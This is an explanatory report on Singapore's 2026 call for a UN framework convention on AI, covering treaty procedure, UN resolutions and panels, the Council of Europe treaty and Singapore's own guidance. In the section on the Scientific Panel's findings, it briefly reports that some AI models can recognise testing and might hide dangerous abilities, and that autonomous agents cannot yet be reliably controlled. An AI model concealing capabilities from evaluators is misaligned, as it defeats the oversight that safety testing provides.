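# Singapore's September 2026 call for a United Nations convention on artificial intelligence

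## What a UN framework convention is and how one is made

On 25 September 2026, Singapore's Foreign Minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked at the Asia Society in New York whether the world needs a United Nations (UN) convention on artificial intelligence (AI), according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). The next day, he told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). He raised the idea for discussion and offered no draft text.

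### What binds whom

A convention is a treaty, a written agreement that creates legal rights and duties between the states that join it. In the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary from 1999, the word generally means a formal treaty among many states, usually open to all or most of the world's governments. Governments have also made treaties called agreements, pacts and charters, which have the same legal force and are covered by the same body of treaty law.

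A convention binds each state that has formally agreed to it. If 100 states join, the other 93 UN members have no duties under it, although a rule that nearly all states follow can over time become customary international law, which binds other states too. Treaties do not normally bind companies directly. A firm that trains AI models would be bound by the convention's rules only through laws its own government passed to carry them out.

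A General Assembly resolution has much less force. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the Assembly, but its resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations, and even a government that voted for one can disregard it without breaking international law. The Assembly does control the UN's own budget and committees, so it can open treaty talks, but it cannot impose the resulting treaty.

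Declarations are usually political statements, and governments often choose the word because they do not want legal duties. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development is the standard example. But the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty despite its name, so whether a declaration is binding depends on what the parties intended. A voluntary code is looser still. It describes good practice for whoever chooses to follow it, as the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 1995 code on responsible fishing does for governments and fleets. Breaking it has no legal consequence unless a national law or a contract incorporates it.

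Balakrishnan's phrase was "framework convention", which is narrower than "convention". A framework convention sets aims, principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. These are often protocols, which are further treaties made under the framework that each state must join separately. The method suits governments that agree there is a problem but not yet on what each should do about it. They get a permanent forum and regular reporting early on, but they may get nothing more, since joining the framework doesn't commit a state to accepting a protocol.

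### From a resolution to a text

UN treaty talks commonly start with a General Assembly resolution that sets up a negotiating committee and gives it a task. For climate change, the Assembly passed that resolution on 21 December 1990. The committee first met in February 1991, with instructions to finish before the Rio summit of June 1992, and adopted a text on 9 May 1992. Seventeen months from resolution to text is very fast. The deadline and a scientific assessment that governments had received in 1990 helped, but the speed also meant weaker commitments. The United States refused binding limits on emissions, and the text gave industrialised countries only the aim of returning to their 1990 levels by 2000.

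The law of the sea took far longer. The Assembly convened a conference that first met in December 1973 and adopted its convention in April 1982. The conference had to decide how far territorial waters reach, who may fish where, how warships pass through straits, who may mine the deep seabed, and how to settle disputes. Delegates negotiated these issues as a package, so no one could secure a gain on one point until the others were settled.

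Other UN bodies besides the General Assembly can also start treaty talks. The governing council of the UN Environment Programme, a much smaller body, started the ozone talks with a decision in May 1981, and they produced the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985.

Negotiators can adopt a text by consensus or by vote. In consensus, the chair declares the text adopted and no delegation formally objects. This is a weaker requirement than unanimity, because a government that dislikes the result can stay silent and record its complaints afterwards. In a vote, every state takes a public position and the text passes if it wins a set majority. At a treaty conference, the default majority is two-thirds of the states present and voting, according to the United Nations guide.

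Consensus lets a determined government hold out for weaker wording, and a powerful one can hold out longest. A vote can adopt the text over that government's objection, but the government can then refuse to join the treaty. This happened at the UN conference on the law of the sea. Its delegates had agreed to vote only after exhausting every effort at consensus, and they kept to that for eight years. Then the Reagan administration, which objected to the rules on seabed mining, asked for a vote. The convention passed by 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and remains outside the treaty more than four decades later, even though other governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 largely to meet its objections.

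The UN's cybercrime convention, its most recent treaty on a digital subject, by contrast began with a divided vote. Russia started the process, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted to open talks, with 79 in favour, 60 against and 33 abstentions. The Assembly adopted the finished convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2024). Russia had asked for a treaty that covered "extremism" and "discrediting the authorities" but got one on hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. A treaty can therefore be adopted after a contested start, though it may differ greatly from what the country that proposed it wanted.

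### From a text to a duty

Adoption fixes the treaty's wording but does not oblige any state to join. States can then sign it. In most large treaties, signing imposes no positive duties, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains. It signals that a state intends to join, and in the meantime the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Ratification is how a state that has negotiated or signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. This often involves a vote in parliament and new legislation, but it counts internationally only once the government deposits a signed instrument with the treaty's custodian, usually the UN Secretary-General. There is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can join later by accession, a single step with the same legal effect.

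States can also ratify a convention with reservations, which are statements that exclude or alter particular provisions for the state making them. The climate and ozone conventions forbid reservations, and the law of the sea convention allows only those it expressly permits. The cybercrime convention is more lenient. Qatar ratified it while declaring itself not bound by articles 14 to 16, which deal with child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The number of ratifications can therefore overstate how much the parties have agreed to.

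The treaty becomes law for its parties when it enters into force. Its text sets the condition for this, usually a number of ratifications followed by a waiting period. The ozone convention needed 20 ratifications, the climate convention 50 and the law of the sea convention 60. Negotiators sometimes make entry into force also depend on which countries have ratified, so that a treaty does not start without the countries that matter most. This can keep a treaty from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it.

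The cybercrime convention will enter into force 90 days after its 40th ratification. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states signed, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The official treaty record, the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, lists ratifications by Qatar in February 2026 and by Azerbaijan and Viet Nam in April. On 4 December, Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories, not including the United States, and still only three ratifications. Even Russia has yet to ratify; Meduza expected the government to send the text to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

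Signing is easy by comparison. Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that thirteen states, including India, Indonesia and Norway, signed that convention between 22 and 25 September 2026, the week of Balakrishnan's speech. Singapore had not signed by the end of that month.

The table gives the intervals for the four treaties in months, rounded. The count starts with the first session of the conference for the law of the sea treaty, and with the decision to open talks for the other three. The cybercrime figures run to 5 December 2026.

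| Treaty | Start of talks to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Adoption to first further treaty under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the sea (1982) | 101 | 151 | 147 (agreement on seabed mining) |
| Ozone (1985) | 46 | 42 | 30 (Montreal Protocol) |
| Climate (1992) | 17 | 22 | 67 (Kyoto Protocol) |
| Cybercrime (2024) | 60 | not in force after 23 | none yet |

These four treaties are a small sample, and one biased towards success, because all four negotiations produced a text. By contrast, governments opened negotiations on plastic pollution in March 2022, missed their deadline at the end of 2024 and adjourned in August 2025 without adopting a treaty.

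### Meetings of the parties and protocols

Once a convention is in force, its parties meet regularly, often every year, at what most treaties call a conference of the parties. They review how the treaty is working, agree a budget and decide whether to negotiate anything further. The rules for these meetings can themselves be hard to agree on. Parties to the climate convention have been unable to agree on a voting rule since their first conference in 1995, so they still take nearly all their decisions by consensus. In January 2026, the cybercrime negotiators also failed to agree on rules for their future conference, because they disagreed over how far civil society groups could take part (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*).

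The ozone treaties are the best argument for starting with a framework. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little of its parties. They agreed to cooperate on research, share information and take "appropriate measures", but the convention set no limits on any chemical. The conference that adopted it also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue work towards a protocol, if possible by 1987. Two months later, British scientists published their finding of severe ozone loss over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying gases, and halve it by the end of the 1990s.

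The protocol put economic pressure on countries to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with those that stayed out. It also let the parties tighten the cuts on chemicals already listed, by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, and the new limits bound every party without another round of ratification. By 1992 the parties had used this power to bring the end date for chlorofluorocarbons in industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had longer to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for it.

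It is hard to say how much of this the framework itself achieved. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and governments could count the tonnes produced and traded. The climate convention had the same legal design but none of those advantages. Its Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set numerical emissions limits for industrialised countries only. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The protocol could not take effect until its parties included countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, which delayed it until February 2005, after Russia joined. The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took effect in under eleven months, partly because its obligations were easier to accept. Each party must submit a target of its own choosing and report on progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target.

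The law of the sea convention settled most of its detailed rules at the outset, unlike a thin framework, but its parties have still added to it. Countries adopted the latest addition, an agreement on marine life in waters beyond any country's control, by consensus in June 2023, and it entered into force in January 2026. Balakrishnan praised it at the UN in 2024 as a crucial step in strengthening the original convention, according to The Star's *UN cannot allow violations of international law to become normalised* (2024).

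Governments are already discussing a protocol to the UN cybercrime convention, which needs 37 more ratifications to take effect. The committee that wrote the convention also has a mandate to negotiate a supplement, as the United Nations (2024) announced on the day of adoption. Some proposals concern AI. Anjum and Abdalla report that China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, and that Russia's longer list of proposals covers the criminal use of AI, extremism and public disorder.

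The early timing is not in itself a reason for alarm, since governments adopted the Montreal Protocol a year before its parent convention took effect. But in that case everyone could see what the parent convention lacked. Anjum and Abdalla argue that nobody has yet shown a similar gap in the cybercrime convention, because its wording is technology-neutral and can already cover offences committed with AI. Britain has asked for a two-part test before any new offence is added: whether the convention falls short, and whether other treaties leave a real gap. The European Union, Norway and New Zealand have urged similar restraint. At a UN meeting in January 2027, governments are to consider whether to negotiate.

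## International rules on AI before September 2026

By September 2026 the UN had not written a treaty devoted to AI. Its members had adopted recommendations, appointed an expert panel and held one conference. The only treaty on the subject came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, and it had not entered into force.

### Two resolutions in 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. The Assembly encouraged governments to test AI systems for risks before using them, and called on all states to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution was not binding and did not cover military AI.

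China's resolution followed on 1 July 2024, with American support and more than 140 co-sponsors. It covered capacity-building, which in UN usage means helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. Governments urged richer states to share knowledge and technology but set no funding amount or deadline. They also called for a "non-discriminatory" business environment, wording that fits China's long-standing complaint about American export controls on chips.

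Agreement came easily because neither text placed obligations on states. Still, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were willing to back each other's drafts in 2024. The US text emphasized safe systems and the Chinese text emphasized access, a difference that has divided UN discussions of AI ever since.

### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had meanwhile asked a group of 39 experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, how the world should govern the technology. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. It is best known for its count of the countries that took part in seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the Bletchley Declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Only the seven members of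 the G7 took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none.

Most of the seven initiatives came from groups of wealthy states that many of the 118 countries could not join, so the figure measures which countries were included in the initiatives. It is weak evidence of whether those 118 countries regulate AI at home.

The experts recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small UN office for AI. They also considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it at that stage. They wrote that states might need an institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious, a question Balakrishnan raised again two years later.

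Governments took up the two least demanding ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology annexed to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In it, governments committed to create a scientific panel on AI, according to the UN's website for the panel, and to hold a global dialogue on AI governance. The Compact is not a treaty, and it left the details of the panel and the dialogue to later talks, which took eleven months.

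### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must publish a report that synthesises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a danger but cannot tell governments how to respond. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no country or employer may have more than two people on the Scientific Panel.

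The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that lasts at most two days a year. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards. Delegations do not negotiate a text at the meeting.

Neither body can make rules. The Panel has no right to inspect laboratories, demand documents from companies or test models, and the Dialogue cannot adopt binding decisions. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. The Assembly gave them no new money, so the UN Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and donors may contribute voluntarily.

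Governments agreed to these bodies but wanted different things from them. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, warned that the bloc had been flexible in the talks but had not given up its demand for capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. The United States let the AI resolution pass, though that same morning it called for a recorded vote on an unrelated text and cast the only vote against it.

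The United States changed its tone within a month. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a UN Security Council debate that the country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York the next day.

The disagreement came to a head on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly voted on Guterres's list of 40 names. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Ukraine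 supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank.

The American delegate also complained that the selection lacked transparency, and said Washington would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. Guterres replied that three UN offices and agencies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The United States, China and Germany each had two nationals on the Panel, the most the resolution allows, and Singapore had one.

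The result shows that the American position had almost no open support, but not that 117 governments wanted binding rules. They were voting on a list of experts whose reports are not binding.

### What the Panel found

The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, given on its *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The experts also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

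The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, had begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds. But the companies set those thresholds themselves, and no outsider verifies them. Companies also design most of the safety tests. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel concluded that without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance that AI is safe depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

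Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and the experts warned that a model might then hide a dangerous ability, whether or not it was instructed to. The experts also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, will follow instructions.

According to the Panel, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Rules that bound both the United States and China would therefore have covered the home countries of nearly nine in ten of that year's notable models. Private firms built 91% of the total. Capacity to supervise AI is also scarce. The Panel repeated the UN trade and development body's figure of 118 countries outside the main governance discussions, and added that most governments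 in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to understand the technology's rapid changes.

The report carries some weight because experts from the United States, China and Russia, among others, broadly agreed on it. But no member had to endorse every point, and none spoke for a government. The Panel also did no testing of its own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Guterres, by contrast, told governments at the launch "do not wait", *'The science is here'* (UN News, 2026) reported.

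### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. The United States took part at working level, and its delegate, a White House adviser, talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

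The meeting ended with a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw "emerging convergence". Participants broadly agreed that AI's promise for development has to be weighed against its risks, and that closing gaps in computing power, data and skills requires sustained investment. They also broadly agreed that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life, and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

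Safe and secure AI had its own plenary session in Geneva, but none of the four areas includes testing frontier models, setting limits on them or checking what their developers do. This may reflect governments' priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the consultations beforehand, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. A proposal for a treaty on safeguards therefore has to win over many governments that came to the UN mainly for help in obtaining and using AI.

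The Dialogue's next session, the last under its current mandate, is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. That year's co-chairs have the somewhat stronger task of consulting governments and seeking agreement on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Assembly can decide at that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The co-chairs' consultations are the closest the arrangement comes to a negotiation, but the resolution does not mention a treaty.

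### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and several other non-European states had helped negotiate it.

The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from design to retirement. Its parties must make sure people can challenge decisions in which AI played a significant part, and must assess and reduce risks to rights. They must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium, though the convention itself bans nothing. It has no specific rules for the most capable models.

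Its duties are firmest for governments. Article 3 of the text published by the Council of the European Union requires each party to apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. A party must also address the risks from all other private activity, either by applying the convention's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU join. These other measures can be less strict, as long as they fit the treaty's purpose.

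The choices so far differ. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its main AI law, the AI Act, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. So a company that builds a frontier model on its own behalf could face quite different duties in two countries that have both joined the convention.

The Council of Europe convention has a wider exemption for national security. Parties need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests, although they are still supposed to respect international law in those activities. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says the exemption covers such work whoever carries it out and calls it a "blanket exemption". That label is a little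 strong, since the parties' other human rights obligations still apply. But the convention's duties on transparency and risk assessment do not, and a government can decide for itself what counts as security.

Another exemption, which may matter more for frontier models, generally covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. Much of what worries governments about frontier AI happens before release, when a company trains a model, discovers what it can do and perhaps uses it internally. A treaty that required pre-deployment testing would have to cover that period.

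In October 2026, two years after the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU had completed on 15 May 2026. The signatories included Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States. Albania became the 21st on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe announced. The convention takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more were still needed.

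Singapore and China could not have signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty because they did not help to draft it. Such countries can join only once the treaty is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them. The treaty is therefore unlikely to lead to worldwide rules, even if the ratifications it still needs come soon.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), the organisation is an independent intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation on AI and its development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Guterres attended the ceremony.

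More countries soon joined. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that representatives of five of them, including Brunei, Iran and Viet Nam, attended a signing meeting on 31 July. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists 37 members. The members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

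The United States, Britain, Japan, India and every EU country are missing from the list. Singapore is also missing, although seven other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, including its neighbours Malaysia and Indonesia, have joined. Only Georgia has signed both this agreement and the Council of Europe's convention.

A council of members will take the organisation's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC lists the organisation's priorities as capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support for the UN's role. The agreement's aims include reducing risks, but none of these priorities requires companies to test their models or accept inspection. SESEC says members with little technology of their own may adopt Chinese standards, though it leaves the question open. Members could later use the council to negotiate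 firmer rules, which might bind developers in China but would not bind the American companies that build many of the leading models.

### The missing duty on frontier developers

By September 2026, some jurisdictions had binding rules for frontier developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. China requires providers of many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, with a strong emphasis on controlling content. These laws can influence foreign companies that want access to these markets, but other governments have no obligation to match them.

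The United States had chosen a voluntary system. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the federal government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, Tanner and colleagues explain. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or prior approval. AI companies' main international promise was also voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies undertook to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point a model's risks would be intolerable. In practice, developers set these thresholds themselves, as the Scientific Panel found.

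An American or Chinese company that released a dangerous model without testing it might have broken a law in the EU or its home country, or violated its own published policy. Its government would not have broken a treaty on AI safety, because none was in force. No international body had the authority to examine the model before its release or to order the company to withdraw it.

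## How Singapore came to favour international rules on AI

Singapore placed no such duty on frontier developers at home either. From 2019 its government relied mainly on voluntary guidance, backed by existing laws and a few new ones for particular harms. Abroad, its ministers had called since 2023 for the UN to take up AI, in increasingly firm language.

### Guidance for companies that use AI

The government published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and revised it a year later. The framework advised companies to make sure they could explain decisions made with AI, and to involve people more closely where a mistake would do more harm. In 2022 the government launched AI Verify, a toolkit that helps companies check whether an AI system's results are fair and robust, according to Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). Companies run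 the tests themselves, and no law requires them to. A framework for generative AI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute followed in 2024. The institute tests models for safety risks but cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry (MDDI) called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, issued a new version in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

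IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to assess how much harm an agent could do before they deploy it. This depends on what actions the agent can take, whether anyone can reverse them and how much the agent decides for itself. An agent that can only read a customer database carries less risk than one that can change the records or make payments. The framework therefore advises companies to limit each agent's tools and access, and to give it an identity so that staff can trace what it did.

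Companies should also settle who is responsible, both internally and among their suppliers, and decide which actions an agent needs a person's approval to take, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously watch every agent when a company runs many, and that they tend to trust automated systems too much. The May version suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. These measures could help identify reviewers who approve everything within seconds and are probably not checking much.

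The rest of the advice is to test agents before launch, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards. Companies should also tell users what an agent can do and what data it can access, and train employees to supervise it.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A court could still hold a firm liable under ordinary contract or tort law if its agent caused harm. IMDA wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, so a company that trains a frontier model abroad is not its main audience.

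### The binding exceptions

Singapore has legislated on narrower matters. In October 2024 Parliament banned realistic fake content that shows election candidates saying or doing things they did not. The ban applies from when an election is called until voting closes. A social media company that defies an order to remove such content faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The ban covers manipulation by any digital means, not only AI, which may be why the law firm HSF Kramer still lists Singapore as having no AI-specific legislation.

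In 2025 Parliament required online services to remove certain harmful content once told about it. Teo explained in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) that platforms had argued they did not generate the abusive images, many of which showed women and children, and that the government accepted this but still required them to act. The law also provides for an Online Safety Commission, whose remit includes AI-enabled harassment, according to Conventus Law.

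An opposition-style question from the member of parliament Alex Yeo in July 2026 drew out the government's general test.

Yeo, a member of the governing party, asked what would make a high-risk use of AI warrant regulation and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions. MDDI (2026) replied that the need for rules depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. The ministry gave no threshold for regulation and made no commitment on human oversight. It said that initially voluntary guidelines give regulators useful feedback for later policy, so the government presents some of its voluntary guidance as a first stage.

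### From dialogue to guardrails at the UN

Balakrishnan discussed AI at length in *National Statement by Dr Vivian Balakrishnan, Minister for Foreign Affairs* (2023), his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2023. ChatGPT was less than a year old, but he was already describing a next stage in which AI agents would negotiate and transact with one another and with people. He was more worried about war, saying that AI-enabled weapons would leave leaders far less time to decide and raise the risk of unintended conflicts. He asked for "an inclusive global dialogue" at the UN, and for governments to consider urgently how to oversee such systems.

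A year later, in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's National Statement* (2024), he said Singapore strongly supported the Global Digital Compact and the wider Pact for the Future, which governments had adopted the day before. He also said digital technologies needed "common rules". That phrase is firmer than "dialogue", but the Compact has no legal force. In his General Assembly speech that month, he also called for new instruments to strengthen international law, The Star reported, though his example concerned the oceans.

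Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the Security Council on 25 September 2025 that it was "vital to have guardrails in place" for AI (*Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, 2025). He argued that nuclear deterrence assumes a human adversary with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life, and that this assumption fails if governments hand strategic decisions to AI systems. He suggested that the Security Council might have to coordinate a response if an AI incident threatened to set off a conflict. Two days later, he told the General Assembly that AI "requires guardrails" (*Renewing Our Commitment to Multilateralism in an Era of Turbulence*, 2025).

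His examples of guardrails were modest, including Singapore's own principles for military AI and an international process on responsible military use, whose declarations are voluntary. He did not propose an AI treaty in his 2023 speech, his statement on the Compact or either of his 2025 speeches. The UN bodies he supported, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, cover only non-military AI, so they could not deal with much of what he feared.

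### Scientists and small states

Singapore also tried to get researchers from rival countries to agree on which AI safety problems still needed solving. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials, including some from American and Chinese institutions and leading AI companies. The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, sorts these problems into assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it once it is in use. It argues that competitors can share some safety work without losing their advantage, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

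The Consensus is a research agenda and does not bind any government. It is still useful groundwork for a treaty, because negotiators can hardly require a test that nobody knows how to carry out. Singapore held a second exchange in 2026, and Teo expected systems of many interacting agents to be a major topic.

Singapore's work with small states focused more on using AI than on restraining it. Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group with about 108 members, according to *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026). In 2022 it set up a digital branch of the forum for sharing experience and training, and in 2024 it launched an AI Playbook for Small States with Rwanda. The forum's members make up more than half of the General Assembly, but they do not vote as a bloc. Years of practical help may make these governments more willing to listen to Singapore, but it does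 not guarantee their support for a treaty.

### Why a small state wants treaties

Singapore has about six million people and trains no frontier models. A national programme builds language models for Southeast Asia, but the recent ones are adapted from foreign companies' open models. The most powerful systems that Singaporeans use therefore come from abroad, and Singapore has little influence over how their developers test them. Its market is smaller than the European Union's, so a developer that disliked Singapore's rules could more easily give up its customers there.

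A country that stayed out of the AI market would still face AI's risks. Josephine Teo spoke of AI's "inherently transboundary nature" in *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (2025), when the UN launched the Global Dialogue. In February 2026 she rejected as unachievable the idea that a country can secure its sovereignty by confining all its AI within its borders, and said that trying would cut many countries off from the most advanced applications.

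Teo likes to compare AI to aircraft. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said that February, but it could not run a busy airport without caring how aircraft are built, repaired and guided in flight. If it wants people across the region to adopt AI, it has to care about the safety of models it does not make. The argument is also commercial, since Singapore wants to be an AI hub.

Balakrishnan made a broader case for international rules in 2025, when he said the post-war system offered small countries a world in which "might did not make right". Singapore's income per head rose from US$500 in 1965 to around US$85,000, and he credited much of the rise to the stability and open trade that common rules allowed. The law of the sea protects the shipping that Singapore depends on, and UN agencies set safety standards for ships and aircraft that it could never have imposed on larger countries.

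But he acknowledged in the same speech that states had not always applied the rules equally, and that the powers that once upheld the system had become less willing to do so. This makes a treaty both more attractive to Singapore and harder to get.

### Singapore's record in the chair

Singapore's diplomats have unusual experience in running such negotiations. Tommy Koh became president of the UN conference on the law of the sea in 1981, when the Reagan administration had just reopened questions that other delegations thought nearly settled. The following year he steered the talks to the adoption of a convention that he called "a constitution for the oceans", but he did not persuade the United States to join it.

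Rena Lee presided over the talks on the high seas agreement, which began in 2018. One of the hardest questions was how to share the benefits from marine genetic resources, which rich countries are best placed to exploit. Delegates settled the text in March 2023 after a final session that ran through the night, and Balakrishnan signed for Singapore that September. In 2025 he cited the agreement as evidence that the multilateral system still works.

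Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired a working group on cybersecurity from 2021 to 2025. The group dealt with how governments should behave online and was separate from the negotiations on the cybercrime convention. Russia wanted the work to lead to a binding treaty, while Western governments preferred voluntary norms. In July 2025 the group agreed on a final report and a permanent UN forum, but not a treaty. Asia News Network's *Weakening of UN would be dire for small states like Singapore* describes this as consensus among major powers. That is an achievement given their rivalry, but it also shows that governments can claim success while avoiding the question of binding rules.

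Singapore has had quicker results on less contentious subjects. A Singaporean chaired the working group behind the UN convention on commercial mediation, and 46 states, including the United States and China, signed it in Singapore on its first day in August 2019. But that treaty helps companies enforce settlements across borders and does not require governments to restrain industries they consider strategic.

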